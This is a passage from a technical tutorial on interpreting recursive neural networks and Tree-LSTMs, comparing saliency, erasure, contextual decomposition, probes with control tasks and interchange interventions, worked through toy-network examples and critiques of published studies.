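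The same paper's LSTM emphasised the first clause, and its bidirectional LSTM emphasised parts of both. All three models process the words in sequence, so the example doesn't show how often saliency fails in recursive networks. But Li and colleagues' explanation applies to both kinds of network. A derivative approximates the network with a linear function, which can describe a highly nonlinear network poorly.

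The toy network can fail in the same way. If the vector for "not" were (0, 3) instead of (0, 1), the sum before tanh for "not good" would be (8.5, −4.5), and the score would be −1.00. Both entries lie on the flat ends of the tanh curve, so small changes to either word have almost no effect, and the saliency of each word is only about 0.001. Yet replacing "not" with "very" would raise the score by 1.46. A program that rescales the colours for each sentence would make the picture worse by giving both words the same strong colour.

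The original toy network also relies on saturation to negate. The entry that "not" saturates has a slope of only 0.0005, so the derivatives barely reflect this step. Saliency is therefore least reliable for the mechanism that a basic recursive network needs to negate.

### Forget gates as branch widths

In a Tree-LSTM, the forget gates determine how much of each child's memory the parent keeps. A simple way to visualise this is to draw each branch with a width proportional to the average value of the child's forget gate. Tai and colleagues suggest that a Tree-LSTM can learn to emphasise semantic heads, the words that contribute most to a phrase's meaning. If it does, the branches leading to heads should be wider. In English, the verb usually comes first in a verb phrase and the noun usually comes last in a simple noun phrase, so checking both kinds of phrase would distinguish emphasis on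 heads from emphasis on one side.

However, a wide branch can carry almost no memory. Suppose one entry of memory is 0.8 in the left child and −0.05 in the right, with forget gates of 0.1 and 0.9. The right branch is nine times as wide, but it passes up only −0.045, while the left passes up 0.08. Basing the widths on the size of f ⊙ c, the memory that reaches the parent, would correct this.

Averaging causes another problem when one follows a word through several levels. An average gate of 0.5 can mean that every entry is 0.5, or that half of the entries are 1 and the others 0. After five levels, the first case leaves about 3% of every entry, while in the second, half of the memory could survive intact if the same entries stay open throughout. Multiplying the gates along the path separately for each entry, and averaging only at the end, preserves this difference. The result still covers only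 the direct route through the memory cells, and a child also affects its parent through the gates and the candidate content.

In *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2016) plotted a Tree-LSTM's input gates instead of its forget gates. Their system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They plotted the length of the input-gate vector at every node for one contradiction that the tree model recognised and their sequential model did not. Two nodes had larger values, which they interpret as meaning that those nodes were important to the decision.

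That conclusion doesn't follow from the plot alone. An input gate multiplies new content, so an open gate adds little if that content is close to zero. In Chen and colleagues' system, each node also receives its own information about how the two sentences compare, and the final classifier uses an average and a maximum over all nodes as well as the root. A node can therefore affect the decision without its memory reaching the root. Chen and colleagues offer some further evidence, since the system's attention component matched the two nodes to the same node in the other sentence, but this is still a single example.

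### Adding derivatives to a gate plot

Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, examined the sequential version of the same system and plotted each gate next to its saliency. They paired a sentence about a kid playing in a garden with three others. The correct answer was contradiction for "A kid is taking a nap in the garden", entailment for "A kid is having fun in the garden", and neither when "with her family" was added to that second sentence.

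The attention weights, which show how the system aligns words between two sentences, looked similar in all three cases even though the decisions differed. The saliency of those weights, however, differed clearly. For the sentence about the family, the saliency of the gates was concentrated on "with her family", the phrase that makes the difference between entailment and neither. Three examples are too few to show how often saliency picks out the words that matter to the decision.

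The same idea carries over easily to a Tree-LSTM. Let g be the derivative of the score with respect to the parent's memory cell c. Since c = i ⊙ u + f₁ ⊙ c₁ + f₂ ⊙ c₂, the derivative with respect to the left child's forget gate is

```
∂s/∂f₁ = g ⊙ c₁
```

It includes the contents of the child's memory, c₁, and how strongly the score responds to the parent's memory, g, which the gate's value leaves out. Multiplying it by f₁ and summing the entries gives a signed estimate of how much the memory passing along the branch contributes to the score. The branch's width can show the size of the estimate, and its colour can show the sign. As with saliency, the estimate can be close to zero when the network is saturated.

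### Erasing a word or phrase

Erasure removes part of the input and measures the change in the output, so it needs no derivatives. In a recursive network, erasing a phrase only requires replacing its node vector and recomputing the nodes between it and the root. A Tree-LSTM also requires replacing the node's memory cell, which would otherwise carry the phrase's content up the tree.

What to put in its place is harder to decide. Many implementations use a vector of zeros, which looks neutral but may be an input that the network never meets in training. The table compares three ways to remove "not" from two toy phrases:

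| Change | "not good", originally −0.46 | "not bad", originally +0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "not" with a zero vector | +0.89 | +0.89 |
| Replace "not" with "very" | +0.46 | −0.46 |
| Delete "not" and its parent node | +0.50 | −0.50 |

With a zero vector as the left word, both phrases score +0.89, higher than any phrase in the toy table. The left word normally pushes one of the two entries down before tanh. A zero vector leaves neither entry low, so both come out close to 1 whether the right word is "good" or "bad".

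For "not good", the zero vector exaggerates the effect of "not" but gets its direction right. For "not bad", it wrongly suggests that "not" lowers the score by 0.43, while the other two methods show that "not" raises it by more than 0.9.

Replacing a word with another of the same kind keeps the input similar to those the network was trained on, but the result depends on the replacement. For example, replacing "not" with "very" tests something different from replacing it with "hardly", which is also negative. Reporting the range of results across several replacements shows how much the choice matters. Deleting the word avoids this choice, but it changes the tree and may leave an ungrammatical phrase.

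Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used erasure to rank words in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They worked with recurrent networks and converted the tree's phrases to sequences. If L is the negative log-probability of the correct label, a word's importance is

```
(L without the word − L with the word) / L with the word
```

averaged over the test examples that contain the word. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but its tables follow this one.) "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the bidirectional LSTM, 32 in the ordinary LSTM and 3.3 in the basic recurrent network. They conclude that the LSTMs are more sensitive to words that indicate sentiment, presumably because of their gates.

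Dividing by the original L makes importance scores harder to compare between networks. Suppose that erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35 in one network and from 0.80 to 0.35 in another. The importance scores are about 104 and 3.7. Much of the difference between the networks' scores could therefore come from how confident they were before erasure. The change in log-probability without the division would be easier to compare.

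Negative scores help find errors because they identify words whose removal improves the prediction. In the bidirectional LSTM, "skip" scored −0.83 in the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in a very positive sentence about the summer's "smartest bonehead comedy". In both cases, the network apparently relied on the word's usual sentiment rather than its use in the sentence.

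Erasing one word at a time can also miss words that duplicate each other. If either "brilliant" or "wonderful" is enough to make a sentence positive, removing just one changes little, and neither seems important. Li and colleagues address this by training a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. Erasing a whole subtree removes both words if they are in the same phrase, but not if they are in different clauses.

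### Splitting the output with contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition leaves the input intact. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed it to separate the contribution of a chosen phrase from everything else in an LSTM. They write every node vector and memory cell as a sum:

```
h = β + γ          c = βᶜ + γᶜ
```

β contains what comes only from the phrase, and γ contains everything that involves other words. Applying the readout's weights to the final β gives the phrase's score.

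The method has to carry this split through each operation. Multiplying by a matrix is easy, because the matrix can act on β and γ separately. For a product of two split values, the method multiplies out the sums and assigns each term to β or γ. Suppose the phrase contributes 0.3 to a forget gate's value and the context contributes 0.4, and the memory it multiplies has 0.5 from the phrase and 0.2 from the context. The product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The new β is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the new γ is the remaining 0.34, which includes both terms that mix phrase and context.

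A tanh does not split so neatly. Murdoch and colleagues average the difference that β makes when γ is present and when it is absent. With a bias b, this is

```
new β = ½ [tanh(β + γ + b) − tanh(γ + b)]
      + ½ [tanh(β + b) − tanh(b)]
```

Applying this formula to "good" in the toy network, and adding up both entries as the readout does, gives:

| Phrase | Effect of "good" with the other word present | With the other word absent | Score for "good" |
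|---|---|---|---|
| not good | −1.22 | +0.14 | −0.54 |
| very good | +1.22 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

In "not good", the score for "not" is −0.68 and the remaining constant is +0.76. The three parts add up to the phrase's total of −0.46.

Murdoch and colleagues measure the interaction in a negated phrase by subtracting the scores of its two parts from the score of the whole phrase. This measure misses the negation in the toy network. The bias doesn't belong to either word, so the whole phrase "not good" scores −1.22, and subtracting −0.54 and −0.68 leaves 0. The network negates inside a tanh, and the averaging divides the entire effect between the two words. In an LSTM, by contrast, the gates multiply terms from different words, and these products can appear as an interaction.

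### How well the scores did in tests

Murdoch and colleagues tested their method on an LSTM that classified treebank sentences as positive or negative with 87.2% accuracy. They first compared the method's scores for single words with the fixed weights that a logistic regression gives those words, and found a correlation of 0.76. Integrated gradients, which accumulates derivatives between a baseline input and the real one, reached 0.72. Erasure reached 0.51, and the derivative multiplied by the word vector 0.38.

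They then looked for sentences containing a long phrase with the opposite sentiment. For each method, they measured how well its scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, compared with 0.61 for the derivative multiplied by the vector, 0.58 for erasure and 0.33 for integrated gradients.

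In a third test, they computed interaction scores for negated phrases of fewer than ten words. The scores clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive, such as "isn't a bad film", from those that made it negative, such as "isn't very interesting". With erasure, the two groups' scores overlapped around zero.

The results show that contextual decomposition often agrees with how people judge words and phrases, but it is less certain that the method correctly describes the LSTM. Murdoch and colleagues count it as a success that their method marks "favorite" as positive in "used to be my favorite", while other methods mark it as neutral or negative. But if the LSTM has learned that "used to be" reverses what follows, a more positive last word would make the whole phrase more negative, so a negative derivative for "favorite" would be correct. The methods measure different things, and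 judging them by the word's usual sentiment favours contextual decomposition.

### Removing the influence of context

In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out that contextual decomposition does not fully separate a phrase from its context. The formula for tanh contains γ, so the same phrase can receive different scores in different sentences, as "good" does in the toy example. Jin and colleagues argue that one can measure what two phrases add by combining only if each phrase's own score does not depend on the other phrase.

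Their solution is to average over many contexts. The simpler of their two methods, sampling and occlusion, works as follows:

1. Choose a phrase and remove the words around it, up to a distance of ten words.
2. Use a language model to fill the gaps with plausible words, and repeat this 20 times.
3. For each version, compute the output with the phrase and again with padding in its place.
4. Average the differences.

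The other method, sampling and contextual decomposition, uses the sampled contexts to compute the split at each tanh or similar function. Averaging over the sampled contexts can hide a phrase's effect in a particular sentence. If half of the sampled contexts for "good" in the toy network contain "not" and half contain "very", the effects of −1.22 and +1.22 cancel and "good" appears irrelevant. If one context in ten contains "not" and the rest contain "very", the score for "good" is +0.98. The score depends on how often the language model generates negations.

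Jin and colleagues compared the scores with the treebank's human ratings of phrases. They had trained their networks without these phrase labels. The table shows the correlations:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure with padding | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Phrase fed to the network alone | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.57 | 0.60 |
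| Sampling and occlusion | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Sampling improves results greatly for BERT, but for the LSTM it performs about the same (within about 0.01) as feeding the phrase to the network alone. In a recursive network, a phrase has the same vector inside a sentence as it has alone, so the coloured tree already shows this simple baseline. A method that needs more computation should therefore have to outperform the coloured tree.

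The test also favours methods that ignore context, since the treebank's raters saw each phrase without the rest of its sentence. A method would score lower for correctly showing how a preceding "not" changes the network's treatment of "good". Jin and colleagues separately show that, at least for BERT, filling the context with sampled words works much better than filling it with padding, which supports the general case against replacing words with artificial inputs.

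### A tree drawn over a sequence model

Phrase scores can easily be arranged in a tree, even when the network doesn't use one. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) builds such a tree automatically, using a method called agglomerative contextual decomposition. The method first scores each word. It selects the highest-scoring words, extends each by one neighbouring word, and ranks the longer phrases by how much the extension changes the score. It then selects the highest-ranked phrases and repeats until it has covered the whole sentence.

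In one example, an LSTM wrongly classified a negative review as positive. The drawing contained a positive phrase, "a great ensemble cast", and a longer negative phrase about the cast being unable to lift the film out of the ordinary. Each phrase had the correct sentiment, and the error appeared only where they joined. Singh and colleagues infer that the LSTM had learned a mistaken positive interaction between them.

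The LSTM processed the sentence from left to right, even though the picture resembles a coloured parse tree. The model never computed a separate vector for "a great ensemble cast" or joined two finished phrases. The clustering algorithm chose the groups, and it would have produced a tree for any model that can score groups of words. Jin and colleagues similarly draw BERT's scores on a parse tree that BERT did not receive. A tree-shaped explanation can describe how the output depends on groups of words, but it isn't evidence that the network computes over a tree.

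Singh and colleagues tested their visualisations on 11 graduate students who had taken a machine learning class. The students saw explanations of two models, one of which was a copy of the other with some weights shuffled, and had to pick the more accurate model. For the sentiment models, students did better than guessing only with the agglomerative method and ordinary contextual decomposition. The difference between these two was not statistically significant, so the test doesn't show that arranging the scores in a tree helped. The students did rank the agglomerative explanations highest for increasing their trust in the model, though an explanation can increase trust without being accurate.

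### Adapting the decomposition to a Tree-LSTM

In one respect, contextual decomposition suits a recursive network better than a sequential one. An LSTM has already read earlier words by the time it reaches a phrase, so the context affects the phrase from the start. In a Tree-LSTM, the context first enters at the phrase's parent. One could adapt the method like this:

1. At the phrase's own node, put the whole node vector and memory cell in β and set γ to zero.
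2. At the parent, split the input of every gate, and of the candidate content, into a part from the phrase, a part from everything else and the bias. The sibling belongs entirely to the second part.
3. Multiply out the products for the new memory. Keep terms that come only from the phrase, or from the phrase and a bias, in β. Put the rest in γ, including all the memory passed up by the sibling.
4. Split the tanh of the memory as before and multiply both parts by the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting the output gate did not improve their results.
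5. Repeat this at each node up to the root, checking that β + γ equals the node vector, and apply the readout's weights to the final β.

The main change is the Tree-LSTM's two forget gates, each of which depends on both children. If "not" closes the gate on the memory of "good", the method assigns that effect to γ when scoring "good" alone and to β when scoring "not good" as a phrase. Comparing the two scores could therefore reveal negation that works through the gates.

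The first step fails if another network processes the whole sentence before the tree network does. In Kim and colleagues' model, for example, an LSTM supplies the leaf vectors, so a phrase's vector also contains information about the words before the phrase. The decomposition would have to start inside that LSTM.

Sampling requires a different change, because a Tree-LSTM needs a tree for every sampled sentence. Parsing each sentence again could change the phrase's position or split it up. A simpler option is to keep the tree and replace the sibling phrases along the path with phrases of the same grammatical category from other sentences. This keeps the phrase intact, although the resulting sentences may make little sense.

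### Choosing a method

The amounts of computation below are for a 19-word sentence, whose tree has 36 nodes below the root. A partial pass recomputes only the nodes between the phrase and the root.

| Method | Cost for all nodes | What it measures | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | One forward and one backward pass | Response to a very small change in a vector | Misses decisive words where the network is saturated, and often favours nodes near the root |
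| Forget gates | One forward pass | Share of a child's memory that the parent keeps | Draws a wide branch for memory that is empty or unused |
| Erasure | 36 partial passes per replacement | Change in output after a specific replacement | Gives misleading results for unfamiliar inputs, and overlooks duplicates |
| Contextual decomposition | 36 partial passes with extra arithmetic | Share of the output that a set of rules assigns to a phrase | Lets context into the phrase's score, and can miss interactions inside a tanh |
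| Sampling and occlusion | About 1,440 forward passes with 20 samples | Average effect of a phrase across plausible contexts | Hides what the phrase does in this sentence |

All of these methods are feasible to run on a single recursive network, so computing time is rarely a reason to rely on saliency alone. A practical approach is to use signed derivatives to choose a few nodes, then replace those nodes with several real phrases. Including a few low-saliency nodes also helps, because the most important words can have low saliency when the network is saturated.

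## Testing what a picture suggests

A coloured tree or a plot can suggest what a network is doing. Testing the suggestion requires deriving a prediction from it that could be false and checking that prediction on many examples.

Hupkes and colleagues found that plots had limits when they moved from their recursive network to a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with 15 hidden units. They plotted the values of all 15 units while the network processed three arithmetic expressions. Two units changed sharply whenever the network had to switch from adding to subtracting, so both seemed to track the current sign. But the readout used one of them and barely used the other.

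Any conclusion from such plots rests on a few examples. Plots of single units also miss what several units encode together, and they are hard to read when one unit has several functions. The plots give no numerical score, so it is hard to tell how well a hypothesis fits or whether a rival fits better.

### Diagnostic classifiers

Hupkes and colleagues proposed diagnostic classifiers, or probes, as an alternative. The method has four steps:

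1. State a hypothesis about what the network computes, precisely enough to write it as a program.
2. Run the program on many inputs and record the value it holds at each step.
3. Train a linear model to predict these values from the network's internal vectors at the same steps.
4. Compare the predictions with the correct values on new inputs, and do the same for a rival hypothesis.

Their GRU read expressions in the arithmetic language one symbol at a time, including the brackets, and predicted the answer. A program could do this in two ways. The recursive strategy works out each bracketed part separately and stores unfinished results until it can combine them. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It only has to store the signs that apply to what comes next. For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the two strategies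 hold these values:

| After reading | Recursive | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| the last bracket | −1 | −1 |

After the 3, the recursive strategy has computed 2 − 3 = −1, while the cumulative strategy has computed 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. If a linear model can recover 6 from the GRU's state at this point but not −1, that is evidence that the GRU uses the cumulative strategy.

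The probe is linear so that it reads out information the network has already computed, rather than computing it itself. The GRU's own readout is also linear. Gates are harder to probe because the network uses their values only after a multiplication and a nonlinear function. A more complex probe could account for these operations, but it might also construct features that the network never uses.

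### The strategy of the recurrent network

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs and analysed the best one. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the correct values for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive strategy. Another probe, which predicted whether the next number should be added or subtracted, was at least 98% accurate for expressions with up to five numbers and 93% accurate for those with nine. They conclude that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

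The recursive and cumulative strategies begin and end with the same values, and they agree at every step for expressions that branch only to the left, such as ((5 − 3) − 2). A purely cumulative network could therefore contain some information about the recursive values, so the correlation of 0.52 doesn't mean that the network is partly recursive. The correlation between the two strategies' values would be a useful baseline.

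The cumulative strategy fitted poorly for expressions that branch only to the right, such as (5 − (3 − 2)). Hupkes and colleagues point out that the strategy predicts the opposite, because it needs its stored signs only for left-branching expressions. However, brackets never change the answer in a left-branching expression such as ((5 − 3) − 2), so a network that ignored them would still match the cumulative strategy there. In a right-branching expression, each minus reverses the sign of everything after it, so a network that handles brackets imperfectly would do worse.

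The probe's predictions also changed a little with every symbol, whereas the strategy's total often stays the same for several symbols. Hupkes and colleagues suggest a refined hypothesis in which the network integrates information more gradually. The original hypothesis failed for a particular kind of expression, so further tests can focus on expressions of that kind.

### A different question for recursive networks

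A recursive network has to compute the inner phrases first, so testing whether it follows the recursive strategy is pointless. It is more useful to test what each node vector encodes besides the phrase's result. The vector for (5 + 3) might encode only the answer, 8, or it might also encode that the answer came from an addition or that the first number was 5.

One can train a separate probe for each of these properties. The baseline should be a probe that receives only the correct answer, because the answer alone can reveal a lot about the expression. For example, an expression with a value of 40 must contain at least four numbers, since no number in the language is larger than 10. Only accuracy above this baseline suggests that the vector encodes more than the answer.

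The drawings of the recursive network showed additions and subtractions on separate lines, so a linear probe could probably recover the operator. But the two have similar projections when they are children of another node, so the next composition step seems to make little use of the operator.

The main objection to probes is that they can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units contain i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the second unit. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit has no effect on the output.

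The toy network has the same property. The difference p₁ − p₂ is positive for "not good" and "not bad" and negative for "very good" and "very bad", so a linear probe could always identify the first word. But neither the readout nor W_R uses this difference, so it can affect the output only if the phrase becomes a left child.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) check for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

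They tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on vectors from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. They also tested an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors:

| Probe | Vectors | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
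| Linear | Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely improved its accuracy on the real task but made it far better at memorising. Shrinking that layer raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, didn't help.

The untrained LSTM came within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer on the real task, so accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. But selectivity differed by nearly 11 points, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words in the untrained network. A probe needs both a comparison with random weights and a control task, because they test different things.

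The method doesn't carry over directly to phrases. Geiger and colleagues gave random labels to pairs of phrases, but there were so many different pairs that the control probes performed at chance, and subtracting their accuracy added no information. But for common function words, there were so few pairs that the probe easily memorised them all, and selectivity was close to zero.

A control for node vectors should instead test for a shortcut the probe could plausibly take, such as recognising a node's height in the tree. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.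 Both could be adapted to trees by grouping nodes by height instead of position. If a sentiment probe does no better than one trained on labels shuffled within each height, it has learned nothing about individual phrases.

When a probe predicts a number, such as the value of an expression, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a simple measure:

```
error reduction = 1 − (error on the real values / error on shuffled values)
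```

The result is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a probe that does no better than it does with shuffled values. The paper repeats the shuffling ten times and averages the errors.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity that success on a control task comes only from the probe. A probe can memorise a label for each word only if the vectors identify the word, so the score also depends on the vectors. The paper reports a probing method that reached 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Even a highly selective probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds.

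### Putting one node's vector in another's place

An intervention directly tests whether a network uses the information in a vector, by changing that vector and observing the output. Erasure is one example, but it shows only that a phrase matters. Replacing a node's vector with one from another phrase, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, can also test what the phrase contributes. For example, if a network adds 1 + 2 + 3 by first computing 1 + 2, replacing the vector for that intermediate result with the one for 4 + 5 should change the answer from 6 to 12.

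On a tree, the test works like this:

1. State the hypothesis as a small program with a variable for the chosen node. For example, the program might say that a phrase passes only its sentiment, positive or negative, to the rest of the tree.
2. Choose a base sentence and a source phrase. Run the network on both and keep all node vectors.
3. Set the variable in the program to its value for the source phrase, and record the output that the program now predicts for the base sentence.
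4. Put the source phrase's vector in place of the base node's vector. In a Tree-LSTM, replace the memory cell as well.
5. Recompute only the nodes between the replaced node and the root, apply the readout and compare the result with the prediction.
6. Repeat this for many pairs and report how often the network and the program agree.

*PLOT* (2026) defines this last number as the interchange intervention accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness, because a program can match a network on most pairs but not all.

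Take "not (not good)" in the toy network as the base and "very good" as the source. The inner phrase changes from negative to positive, so the program predicts that the outer "not" will now make the root negative:

```
base: inner node "not good"     (1.00, −0.46)    root +0.43
source vector "very good"       (0.46, 1.00)

W_L x for the outer "not"       (2, −2)
W_R y for the new inner node    (1.46, −1.46)
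sum with b                      (4.46, −0.46)
after tanh                    ≈ (1.00, −0.43)
new root score                ≈ −0.43
```

The prediction is correct. The table adds two replacements that should leave the root's sentiment unchanged, because "not good" and "very bad" are both negative:

| Base | New vector for "not good" | Predicted root | Root before | Root after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
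| not (not good) | very good | negative | +0.43 | −0.43 |
| not (not good) | very bad | positive | +0.43 | +0.43 |
| (not good) good | very bad | positive | +0.90 | −0.46 |

The last tree isn't natural English, but it refutes the hypothesis, which holds for right children only.

Tests need to include pairs for which the program predicts a change. The four two-word toy phrases allow 12 replacements inside "not (…)", and the program predicts no change of sentiment for four of them. A network that ignored the inner phrase would still get those four right. Geiger and colleagues therefore reported success rates based on replacements that changed the output. The other pairs matter too, as the last row of the table shows, so it is best to report the two groups separately.

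In a recursive network, replacing a whole node vector has the same effect as replacing the phrase in the sentence. For example, replacing the vector for "not good" in "not (not good)" with the vector for "very good" gives the same result as computing "not (very good)". The test needs no special access to the network, but it can't show which part of the vector matters. The equivalence doesn't hold if another network processes the whole sentence first, as in some Tree-LSTMs, or if the readout uses more than the root.

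The tree also shows where to intervene. Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, had to search for the right location in BERT, which they had trained to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". Their probes found the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location they examined, but replacing vectors showed that only a few locations stored it in a form that affected the output.

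*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports that the intended explanation of networks trained on images of digits wrongly predicted the results of 52% of the interventions tested. It also proves that observation alone can leave such errors undetected, however many examples one records.

### Replacing part of a vector

To find out what inside a node vector matters, one can replace only part of it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the general method, which is to switch to new coordinates, replace some of them and switch back. For the toy network, let u = p₁ + p₂ and v = p₁ − p₂. Replacing these parts of "not good" in "not (not good)" with values from "very good" gives:

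| Part replaced | New inner vector | Root score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.00, −0.46) | +0.43 |
| v only | (0.00, 0.54) | +0.43 |
| u only | (1.46, 0.00) | −0.43 |
| Both | (0.46, 1.00) | −0.43 |

A probe can read the first word of the inner phrase perfectly from v, but replacing v has no effect on the root because all the influence comes from u.

Replacing only u produces a vector with an entry of 1.46, which is impossible for a tanh network. This does not matter here, because the next step uses only the sum of the entries. In a trained network, an impossible vector might cause behaviour that never normally occurs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to intervene only with values that arise in the model. Whole node vectors from real phrases meet this condition, although the phrase and sentence may still be an unusual combination.

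The right directions in a trained network are not known in advance, so *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses a method that learns them. The method keeps the network fixed and searches for a small set of directions in which replacements produce the outputs that the program predicts. But a powerful search can make almost any program appear to fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the change of coordinates can be arbitrarily complex. It also reports 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

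Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't entirely remove the danger. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can link two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. The toy network again has both, since v distinguishes "not" from "very" and u controls the root. Replacing the whole vector for "not good" with the one for "very bad" leaves "not (not good)" at +0.43. But an intervention that adds a third of the fall in v (2.92) to u raises u from 0.54 to 1.51 and lowers the root score to −0.47. It then looks as if "very" turned the inner phrase positive, although the network contains no such rule.

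Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in trained language models. In one, they linked the gender of a sentence's subject to whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. In another, Llama 3.1 8B, they found a direction that seemed to represent the carried one in two-digit addition. Replacing values along it changed the tens digit as expected. But removing the two-dimensional subspace that contained it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently didn't need that subspace to add. They point out that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof. Anyone who searches for directions in a node vector should therefore also try removing them, and repeat the search on a network with random weights.

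A stricter test builds the replacement vector from the hypothesis instead of taking it from another phrase. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) does this for a network that encodes a command as a vector and decodes it into a sequence of actions. The method approximates the vector using only the command's words and a learned role for each word. The decoder produced the right output 94.8% of the time from these approximations, compared with 98.5% from the original vectors.

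*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) includes experiments on encoders that compute over trees. The roles represented in their vectors depended largely on the decoder, and roles based on tree positions fitted best when the decoder was also tree-based. A tree-based encoder therefore doesn't guarantee that its vectors record each word's position in the tree.

### A protocol for checking a claim

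Suppose that a plot suggests that a network reverses the sentiment of whatever follows "not". The following steps turn this into a test:

1. **State what would count against the claim.** For example, the claim fails if fewer than 80% of replacements after "not" change the root's sentiment as predicted. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but one should choose it before seeing the results.
2. **Use held-out sentences.** Choose the hypothesis, and any directions in the vectors, on one set of sentences and test them on another. Since a phrase's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, a probe can memorise "not good" in one sentence and recognise it in the next. The test set for a probe should therefore exclude phrases from its training set, not just whole sentences.
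3. **Train the network with several random seeds.** Training can fail with some seeds, as it did for two of the recursive networks trained on arithmetic. Reporting the result for every seed shows whether the claim is about the architecture or about one lucky network.
4. **Run the same test on a baseline.** For a probe, use control labels and a network with random weights. For an intervention, use a network with a random composition function and a trained readout. If the baseline passes as often as the trained network, the test is not evidence that training produced the behaviour.
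5. **Match the test to the claim.** A probe is enough to support the claim that a node vector contains a phrase's sentiment. The claim that the network uses this sentiment to compute the root requires an intervention.

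## Whether the tree explains the computation

Most of the pictures so far place a network's numbers on a parse tree. They encourage the reader to assume that the network builds a sentence's meaning phrase by phrase, as the tree suggests. This assumption combines three claims:

1. The network computes in tree order, from the leaves to the root.
2. Each node holds the meaning of its phrase.
3. The particular tree matters, so grouping the words differently would work less well.

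The claim about order is true by design, so only the other two need testing. The vector for "not good" could be little more than a copy of both words, with their combined meaning computed only at a higher node. The equations also work with any binary tree, whether or not its groupings make sense.

In the toy network, the grouping can reverse the sentiment. "Not not bad" scores −0.43 as (not (not bad)) but +0.89 as ((not not) bad). However, the hand-set weights suit only the first grouping, and a network trained on a different kind of tree can learn weights that suit that kind of tree.

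### Nodes that store more than a meaning

Arithmetic has local compositionality, which means that a phrase's value depends only on the individual values of its parts and how they are combined. (5 + 3) equals 8 wherever it occurs, so its node only needs to pass 8 up the tree.

Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, tested whether Tree-LSTMs can also learn a rule that breaks this property. They used the arithmetic language of Hupkes and colleagues but made "0" ambiguous. Below the root's left child, "0" has its normal value. Below the root's right child, it takes the value of the first number in the whole expression. For example:

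```
normal value        (4 + 2) − (0 + 3) =  3
with the exception  (4 + 2) − (4 + 3) = −1
```

The training data contained 14,903 expressions with one to nine numbers, of which 12% were exceptions like this. Dankers and Titov trained networks that used 150-dimensional vectors, with ten random seeds, and tested them on 25,000 expressions with five to nine numbers.

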